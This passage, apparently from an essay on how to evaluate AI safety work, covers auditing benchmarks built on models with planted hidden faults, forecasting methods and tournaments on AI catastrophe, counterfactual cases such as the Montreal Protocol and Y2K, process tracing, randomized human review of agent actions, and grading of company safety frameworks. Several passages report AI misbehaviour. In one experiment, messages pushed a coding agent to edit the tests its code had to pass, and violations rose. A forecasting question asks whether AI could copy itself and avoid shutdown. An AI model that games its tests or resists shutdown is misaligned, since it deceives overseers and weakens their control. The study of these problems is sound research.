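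*AuditBench*, which Marks helped to write, addresses an early complaint that there was only one good model to practice on. It also shows how an average can mislead researchers. When the AI auditor could read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. But on models that give in to users who are wrong, it succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. On models that secretly protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. A researcher trying to raise the average would discard Petri, although an auditor who used both approaches would probably find more. Reporting results for each behavior separately would avoid that mistake, but would lose the single number that makes Marks's proposal attractive.

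Marks himself thinks it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence for auditing methods came from planted faults. He suggests also testing auditors on released models whose natural faults are already known, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. The auditors would have to be unaware of those faults, which is hard to ensure with AI agents whose training data may describe them. A developer could avoid this problem by auditing each new model before release and later comparing the findings with the problems that users report. That would test whether audits predict the faults that occur in use, at least those that are eventually discovered.

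## Using forecasts before the outcome is known

A forecast can be used in place of an outcome that is not yet known. Someone who knows the subject estimates the chance of a disaster by a certain date, and a funder can act on the estimate long before then. The estimate's reliability depends on the forecaster's skill, which researchers usually judge by scoring the forecaster's earlier predictions.

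The most common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. If you believe the chance is p but report f, you raise your expected score by (f − p)², so you do best by reporting your true belief, p.

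A forecaster's score on a single question is mostly luck. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky guessers. The Good Judgment Project, the competition that identified the unusually accurate people known as superforecasters, needed nine months to establish their track records.

Rare disasters make this much harder. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe next year and another gives 1%. If no catastrophe happens, they score 0.000001 and 0.0001, a gap too small to show who forecasts better, since the rain forecast above could change a score by thousands of times as much. The lower forecast would also get the better score in that case, whatever the real risk was.

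Asking more questions helps only slowly. Suppose the two forecasters give the same answers to 100 independent questions, and the true chance of disaster is 1% each time. A single disaster would put the forecaster who said 1% ahead, because it would outweigh about 180 results without a disaster. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 disasters happens, in which case the worse forecaster scores better. The example also assumes 100 independent questions, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

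A year without the event is almost equally likely under both forecasts, so a different scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) adds that feedback on long-range forecasts is slow and that good near-term proxies are hard to find.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When outcomes are distant or rare, evaluators can score forecasters on nearer and more common events, in the hope that those who do well will also judge the long run better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, made it possible to test that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organizers brought together specialists in the relevant dangers and superforecasters with a record of accuracy over short periods. The 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters answered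 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of structured debate barely narrowed the gap. Some of the difference may reflect who took part, since worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the specialists had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

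By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

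The specialists were less accurate than superforecasters about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected a 2024 cost of $3.50 per kilogram, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Pessimists and optimists about long-term risks had similar short-run accuracy, with the correlations between people's accuracy and their risk estimates all close to zero. This is weak evidence that the two sides are equally credible, because there were only 38 questions and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Partly because so many questions were of this kind, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, so a funder should generally prefer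 a group's median to the view of one impressive person.

The specialists were less wrong about how fast AI would improve, but that is not enough reason to trust their 3% estimate, because someone can predict the speed of progress correctly and still misjudge whether AI will kill people.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 was that by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours.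 An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Which nearer events to watch

Forecasters can also say how a nearer event would change their long-run estimate. If U is the disaster and C is the nearer event, a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose you think there is a 1% chance of disaster and a 10% chance that an AI system will seize control of a bank's computers by 2030. If the seizure would raise your estimate of disaster to 5.5%, you would then have to lower it to 0.5% if no seizure happens. The average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.9 percentage points. An event that would raise your estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening gives an average change of about 0.1 points, so it is less informative to forecast even though it is more dramatic.

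McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a measure called value of information to look for good questions about AI. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecast of human extinction.

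Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One question from the interviews asked whether AI systems would do something such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The forecasters' answers implied that learning the result would resolve an average of 3.55% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the most informative of the popular questions.

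The panel was very small, with only eight people, and they spent no more than a minute on many of the forecasts. They also reported how they expected to change their minds, which may differ from how they would actually change them. Not every informative question allows early action. The highest-scoring one, at 6.34%, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response.

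Even the best forecasting questions may leave most of a disagreement unresolved. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks looking for events by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

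The two groups agreed on more than these numbers show. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. One group gave a 40% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the other gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when the danger would arrive, and only a little of that will be settled by 2030.

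### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organizers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close they come to the other team's median, m:

penalty = (f − m)²

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why scoring teams on how well they predict each other's answers could lead them to answer honestly. If a team expects the other to research a question carefully, its best way to predict the other's answer is to do the same.

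Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can win without forecasting carefully. For example, suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they receive a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero and collect it. But if they know that at least one of them always works carefully, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, the others must work carefully too in order to match.

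Forecasters may also gain by ignoring what only they know. For example, someone who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to leave it out of the forecast if the other team has probably missed it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

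In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people predicted quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on Brier-type accuracy (ordinary scoring), and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The median error was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery, measured in standard deviations of the lottery group's results, where lower is better. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values people considered possible, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

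This is good evidence that people try harder when they have to predict a skilled panel, but the experiment left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that neither team can be scored against the truth when a question has no outcome to check. The superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to scoring people against a trusted proxy than to reciprocal scoring.

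Reciprocal scoring also rewards errors that both teams share. In 2022, a superforecaster who privately gave AI an even chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 would have scored best by reporting about 2%, because that was roughly what other superforecasters thought. On AI risk, careful work led one group to 20% and another to 0.12%, which contradicts the method's assumption that such work leads everyone to the same number. The organizers therefore largely determine the answer when they choose the panel.

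### The newest panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. They gave separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

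The Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI models similar questions. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
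| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. That result is a good reason to use AI models for ordinary forecasts, but neither the models nor the experts have a track record on catastrophes. The four models' estimates for 2050 also ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

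Smaller disasters will provide a better test of forecasts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, experts thought there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, which is high enough that researchers could learn something from scoring these forecasts.

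The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models were already out. Forecasts can also be misreported. For another question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario of AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the survey's first report, which the institute has since corrected, treated these shares as probabilities. Someone who expects 20% of the panel to choose rapid progress may be almost certain that progress won't be rapid.

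### Forecasting the effect of a policy

A funder or company usually wants to know how much a strategy would reduce the risk. The obvious approach is to request two conditional forecasts, the chance of disaster if policy A is adopted and the chance if it isn't, and subtract the first from the second.

Suppose forecasters give a 3% chance of disaster with a policy and 5% without it. If the government adopts the policy, researchers can eventually score the 3% forecast but not the 5% one, so nobody will find out whether the two-point difference was right. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets refund bets on the option that wasn't chosen. This is fair to the bettors, but the forecast for that option still can't be checked.

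Subtracting one forecast from the other can also give the wrong answer when both are perfect, because governments may adopt a policy when the danger is high. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which might be most likely when many people are dying. A forecaster could then predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that the mandate saves lives.

The same could happen with AI. Imagine a licensing law that always halves the risk, in a world where the next few years may turn out to be alarming or calm:

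| | Chance | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 10% | 5% | 90% |
| Calm | 80% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |

The average risk is 3.6% in futures with the law, most of which are alarming, and 1.2% in futures without it, most of which are calm. Correct conditional forecasts would therefore make the law appear to triple the risk, even though adopting it in every future would reduce the overall risk from 2.8% to 1.4%.

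Karger and colleagues ask what would happen if the government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and compare the answer with a forecast that assumes no intervention. In 2020 two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The researchers consider the resulting ranking sensible even in hindsight. Nobody could observe the policies' true effects, so the exercise shows that the method is practical but not that the estimates were accurate.

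Forecasters can instead make separate predictions for alarming and calm futures. In the example, they would see that the law halves the risk in both. This method works only if they identify every important factor that affects both the policy and the danger. Even ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. AI models could handle that many, but Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

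The institute is also running experiments in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play both branches many times, so they can see whether a forecaster correctly predicted the decision's effect. Skill at this might not carry over to AI policy, but the experiments would at least show which forecasters understand the causal question.

The expert panel's estimates of risk by 2050 differ fivefold between slow and rapid progress. This difference is also not an estimate of what a policy to slow AI would achieve, because worlds with slow progress may differ in other ways and the policy would have side effects.

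### What a funder or company can use

The long-run forecasts differ too much to set the value of a grant. A strategy that halves the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 lowers it by ten percentage points on the worried group's estimate and by 0.06 points on the skeptics', a roughly 167-fold difference. A funder can still compare two projects aimed at the same catastrophe, because the overall level of risk multiplies the value of both. The comparison then depends on how much each project would reduce the risk, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

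Forecasts of nearer events are more useful. A company can ask outside forecasters how likely a new model is to cause a specified kind of incident within six months, then score the forecasts after that period to learn whose judgment to trust. Some funders also forecast whether their grants will meet their goals. Forecasting questions should be ones that informed people disagree on and whose results would change a decision.

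Conditional forecasts can help a company decide in advance what a test result would mean. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the consequences of several hypothetical results from tests of whether AI can automate AI research. The company only wants to know what a result indicates, so forecasters don't need to know what a policy would cause. If most forecasters would become much more worried after a certain result, the company can decide how it would respond before running the test.

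A forecast cannot supply new evidence that a strategy worked. If a panel lowers its estimate of the risk after a company strengthens its safeguards, the panelists have probably read the same test results as the evaluator, who would count the tests twice by counting both the tests and the forecast. This applies to AI forecasters too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before answering, and those sources can include the company's own account of its safeguards.

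## Working out afterwards whether prevention worked

Once a safety strategy has been in use for some time, an evaluator can look back and ask what difference it made:

effect = what happened with the strategy − what would have happened without it

The evaluator can only estimate the last term, either by finding a comparison group of similar people or places that did not have the measure, or by building a model of the world and running it without the measure. An evaluator who can do neither can still use process tracing, which means checking the evidence for each step by which the measure is supposed to have worked.

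### The world without the Montreal Protocol

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were releasing chlorine there that would destroy the ozone. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, and the huge losses that scientists had predicted did not occur. There is only one atmosphere, so researchers have no comparison group and must use a model to estimate what would have happened without the cuts.

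Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year from 1974. In the simulation, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. By then the midday summer sun at northern middle latitudes burns skin in about five minutes instead of 15.

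The simulation is persuasive mainly because scientists have measured the chemical reactions in laboratories and observed them in the atmosphere. When run with actual past emissions, the same model reproduced ozone and chlorine levels well, though it had slightly too much ozone and an Antarctic polar vortex that was too cold and lasted too long. A simpler model, built differently, gave similar results for the unregulated world. The results for later decades are less certain because no one has observed an atmosphere with that much chlorine. In the simulation, for example, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses in the 2050s through a process that so far occurs at the poles.

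We can't learn from the model how people would have behaved. It assumes that production grows 3% a year until 2065, reaching almost 15 times the 1974 level. That growth rate is slow compared with the 12% to 17% before 1974, but manufacturers might have switched to other chemicals for their own reasons. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how far production would have risen. Chlorine rises steadily through the simulation, so a reader who expects slower growth can look at the results for an earlier year.

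Their scenario also assumes that Molina and Rowland never gave their warning. It therefore estimates the combined effect of the science, the treaty and everything else people did in response. The United States, for example, banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. To isolate the treaty's effect, an evaluator would have to estimate what governments and companies would have done without it, and atmospheric chemistry doesn't help with that.

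The ozone layer's recovery has since provided a separate check. Wang and Solomon compared the timing and location of Antarctic ozone recovery with what natural variation could produce. According to MIT News, their 2025 study was the first to show with high statistical confidence that the recovery is due mainly to the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals.

A single year's ozone hole could not have shown that the Montreal Protocol worked. Anyone who judged the treaty by the latest hole would have thought it a success in 2025 and a disappointment in 2026. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). An unusually strong polar vortex enlarged the 2026 hole, and scientists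 said it would have been larger still without the treaty's cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

### The year 2000 problem

The lack of major computer failures on January 1, 2000 is harder to explain. By some estimates, repairs cost more than $300 billion worldwide, and the programmers who made them found real faults. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants as a test, the security system locked the doors and the time clocks stopped working. Some faults were not repaired in time. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, began to miscalculate pregnant women's ages in January 2000. Staff took months to notice, and more than 150 women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

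The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), made the best-known case that much of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Skeptics point out that places that spent little, such as Italy, Russia, South Korea and many American schools, also saw few failures. About 1.5 million small American businesses had reportedly done nothing to prepare, yet on the first working day of 2000 the US Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. Quiggin argued that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

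This argument relies on a comparison group, and it has two weaknesses. Countries that spent little may have depended less on computers. They also benefited from other people's repairs, because a software company that fixed its product for American customers could send the same fix to Italian ones. Suppose that 10% of important systems would have failed without any repairs, that software companies' fixes cut this to 2% everywhere, and that countries that also made their own repairs cut it to 1%. Someone comparing the countries would conclude that repairs prevented failures in 1% of systems, when all the repairs together prevented them in 9%.

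Quiggin's comparison is still useful for judging whether a single country should have paid for its own repairs. If those figures were right, the repairs would have gained that country only one percentage point, however valuable the worldwide effort was.

The skeptics can explain why unprepared places did well, but they can't dismiss the faults that programmers found. Those faults support the case for the repairs, but they don't show that the faults would have caused a disaster. Chrysler's test comes close to a true counterfactual because it showed what an unrepaired plant would have done. It did not show how long the plant would have stayed shut, which matters because Quiggin's argument depends on most failures being quick to fix. Most plausibly, the danger was real and repairs to hospitals, banks and power systems were worth making, but a good deal of the other work was not.

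### Testing each link in a causal story

Process tracing works more like a detective's investigation. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates it with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, Straker, is found dead. Someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry.

An explanation must be rejected if it fails a hoop test, but passing the test doesn't prove it. One suspect is Simpson, a stranger who had been hanging around the stable. If he was guilty, he must have been able to get opium into the boy's dinner. Only someone in Straker's household could have done that, so the theory that Simpson was the killer fails the test.

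Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing only slightly weakens it, since most murderers aren't caught holding the gun. Straker had an unusual surgical knife with him when he died, which is hard to explain unless he meant to injure the horse. Collier warns that the strength of such a clue depends on background knowledge. The knife would be weak evidence if trainers often carried that kind.

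The same tests could help settle whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led its competitors to adopt similar frameworks. If it did, a competitor must have started work on its framework after learning of Anthropic's plans, so a finished draft from before then would rule the claim out for that company. A message from a competitor's executive saying the company needed a framework because Anthropic had one would be a smoking gun.

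In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends combining these tests with Bayesian methods, which replace a strict pass or fail with probabilities. Suppose an evaluator starts 50% confident that Anthropic influenced a competitor. The timing would fit 95% of the time if Anthropic did influence it and 50% if not. The evaluator would find a revealing message 20% of the time if Anthropic did and 1% if not.

| Evidence | Confidence that Anthropic influenced the competitor |
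|---|---|
| The timing fits | 66% |
| The timing doesn't fit | 9% |
| A revealing message turns up | 95% |
| No message turns up | 45% |

Outsiders can usually check the timing but rarely see the messages, so most claims of influence get no higher than about the 66% level. According to BetterEvaluation, a website for professional evaluators, evidence strong enough to confirm one explanation and rule out the others is rarely available.

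### Randomizing interventions in AI agents

When outcomes are frequent, evaluators can do much better by creating their own comparison group. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, Stanford, November 2026) describes how to do this within a single run of an AI agent. Each time the agent proposes to use a tool, for example to cancel a customer's order, a random draw decides whether a reviewer checks the action or the agent goes ahead without review. The researchers record whether the whole task succeeds. Because the reviews are assigned at random, a difference in success between reviewed and unreviewed actions is evidence that the reviews caused it.

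The value of a review depends on what happens afterward, so the framework estimates the effect of reviewing an action both when later actions still have a random chance of review and when no later actions are reviewed. It also estimates the effect of a whole policy, such as reviewing every cancellation, compared with never reviewing.

Suppose an agent takes two actions in each task, and in 20% of tasks it makes a mistake in the first. Reviewing either action would catch the mistake in time. Reviewing the first action raises the success rate by 20 percentage points if nobody will review the second, but by only 10 if the second has an even chance of review. Reviewing both also raises it by 20 points, rather than 40, because any mistake has already been fixed before the second review.

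The effect with random later reviews can be estimated almost directly from the data. The other two effects are harder to estimate because few runs follow the relevant policy. If ten actions remain, the chance that all ten go unreviewed is one in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate them using a statistical model of how the effect varies with circumstances, and these estimates can be wrong if the model is wrong.

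They checked the model in a simulated online shop, where an agent running GPT-5 nano handled orders and a stronger model reviewed its actions. From 2,280 randomized runs they estimated the effects of nine review policies, then tried each policy directly in 456 new runs. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine policies, and the direct result fell within the model's 95% range for eight. A company could therefore compare many policies using one set of randomized runs.

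Averages can hide where reviews help. With an agent running Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing actions that only looked up information had almost no effect overall, but it helped when the agent was looking up account details. On a set of simulated phone tasks, reviewing the construction of timestamps raised GPT-5 nano's score by 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 12.6. That result needs a separate test because Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of actions without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect on any group, about two or three would look significant by chance.

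The framework can also show when an agent is most vulnerable. In a coding experiment, the researchers randomly gave another agent messages urging it to break the rules by editing the tests its code had to pass. The messages raised the rate of violations by 9.4 percentage points when the agent had one attempt left, and by 3.3 points after its first failure. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

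These experiments used small models, and larger ones may respond differently. The method's main limit, though, is that rare outcomes require far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reviews halve a failure rate of 2%, researchers need about 2,300 runs with reviews and 2,300 without. If the failure rate is one in a million, they need about 47 million of each. For rare disasters, developers could randomize reviews and count a more common precursor, such as attempts to get around a security restriction, but only where it is safe to leave some actions unreviewed.

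### Did the AI safety community change anything?

In the mid-2010s a small community argued that AI would soon become powerful and dangerous, while most computer scientists paid little attention. The community was right about how much AI would improve, which is a good reason to take its forecasts seriously. But accurate forecasts don't show that its efforts to reduce the danger worked.

Skeptics think AI would have developed in much the same way without the AI safety community. Films had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar decades earlier. Companies also had commercial reasons to do some of the same research. The Australian government might have planned its AI safety institute even without local campaigners, since its statements mostly emphasized deepfake pornography and jobs.

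Defenders point to better-staffed government safety institutes, independent testing organizations such as METR, and training programs that brought talented people into the field. Skeptics answer that these are intermediate steps and that nobody has shown they reduced the danger. Defenders reply that AI has not yet been capable of the disasters they fear, so there has been nothing to prevent.

Process tracing could help here, one event at a time. If campaigners influenced the Australian decision, the officials who drafted it must have come across their proposals. A passage copied from a campaign group's paper, mistakes included, would be strong evidence of influence. Even then, the government might have made the same decision two years later without them, in which case the campaigners deserve credit only for two years of the institute's work. These tests can establish that campaigners influenced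 a particular decision, but they can't be combined to estimate how much the community reduced the risk of catastrophe.

Policy advocacy is the hardest case to evaluate. Many groups push for the same law while their opponents adapt, and a campaign can fail for years before an unrelated scandal makes it succeed. Advocates also have a motive to exaggerate their role, and politicians have a motive to deny that anyone influenced them.

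Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt conclude in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that funders should evaluate advocates instead of single campaigns, because a campaign's success or failure doesn't reliably show how good it was. They recommend looking at an organization's long-term influence, its ability to adapt when circumstances change, and its reputation among the people who work with and against it. They think this requires trained judgment and can't be reduced to a formula.

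A funder who judged advocates by wins alone would often back the wrong one. Suppose a good advocate wins 20% of campaigns and a mediocre one wins 10%. After ten campaigns each, there is about a 38% chance that the mediocre advocate has won at least as many, and few organizations run ten major campaigns.

Judging advocates can also mislead funders. A reputation may rest on a few lucky wins, which reintroduces outcome bias. Funders may also be more impressed by people who share their opinions. And a skilled organization can get a law passed that does no good, so funders still need separate evidence about the policy.

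### When a safety measure makes things worse

The evaluator in all these cases may be unsure even whether a measure helped or harmed. Some critics claim, for example, that particular safety research sped up AI development. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more general argument in *AI Safety*, using the doomed rock climber whose chalk lets her fall from higher up. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and argue from four premises:

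1. A failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. But the argument doesn't cover every precaution, since sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

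Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, failure is certain sooner or later. But if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever occurs is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving this way, because it depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if AI helps with safety, a brief period in which danger grows faster than safety improves could be disastrous. These objections suggest that sustained improvement will be difficult, but they don't make failure certain.

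Others accept that a failure will come and propose limiting the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same human weaknesses affect these measures too, that some harm is irreversible, and that limiting damage may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures could both prevent failures and reduce their harm, like handles fixed to the rock, and that these might be worthwhile.

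The remaining replies concern more than the first failure. One is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider too speculative to rely on. Another is that a worse first disaster doesn't have to make the overall outcome worse, which their own example illustrates. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town.

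Cappelen and colleagues answer that the later attacks may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. If the loss of the village made each later attack even half a percentage point less likely, it would save an expected 2,150 lives, more than the 2,000 lost in the village. The argument against safety measures is therefore strongest if people learn a great deal from early disasters and little from anything else.

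When a filter blocks a dangerous answer and records the attempt, its developers can study the failure without anyone being hurt. They can also learn from near misses and deliberately planted faults. A safety measure that keeps such records can prevent an early disaster while preserving some of what people would have learned from it, although governments may respond less strongly to a log of blocked attempts than to a tragedy.

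The premise that safety measures lead to more powerful systems is easier to defend, because safeguards can make it acceptable for a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic, for instance, withheld Mythos but released the more restricted Fable 5. An evaluator who credits those restrictions with blocking attacks should also count any harm from a release that the restrictions made possible.

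## Grading how AI companies manage risk

A grader can assess a company's plan for handling dangerous models without waiting for a disaster or working out what would have happened without it. The main document to grade is the company's safety framework, its published policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 international summit in Seoul.

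A grader has to choose criteria, decide what counts as evidence, score each company and combine the scores. Two current schemes differ greatly in these choices.

### SaferAI's checklist

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, the organization behind the nine cyberattack models. Its 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They cover four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

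Each criterion has its own checklist. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept from each kind of danger, for instance as a number of deaths from biological weapons. The scorer looks for this in the framework and gives one of seven marks, from 0% if the company doesn't mention it to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers divided up the initial scoring and two others checked it. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can see the basis for any score it disputes.

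Weighted averages of the criteria give a score for each group, and the overall score is the plain average of the four groups. For Anthropic:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

This was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, which makes models for businesses, came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision from any framework for each criterion would score 54%. Its framework would include a formal risk committee like that of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, and a safety advisory group like OpenAI's. At least one company has already made each of these promises. But 16 of the 65 best scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models may find it easy to promise precautions it doesn't expect to need.

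Anthropic's lead depends on how much each category counts toward the total. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind, which scored 21% and 20% overall, would be tied. Giving governance a quarter of the total is a judgment, and nobody has measured how much governance contributes to safety.

Scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals because they show a company what to fix. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they commit to looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored 10% or less. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

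Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method scores whether a framework contains a commitment, but can't tell whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could earn a high mark for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Scoring also requires judgment, for example to distinguish "partially addressed", which earns 25%, from "moderately addressed", which earns 50%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, but a reader may reasonably want someone else to check that score.

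### The AI Safety Index

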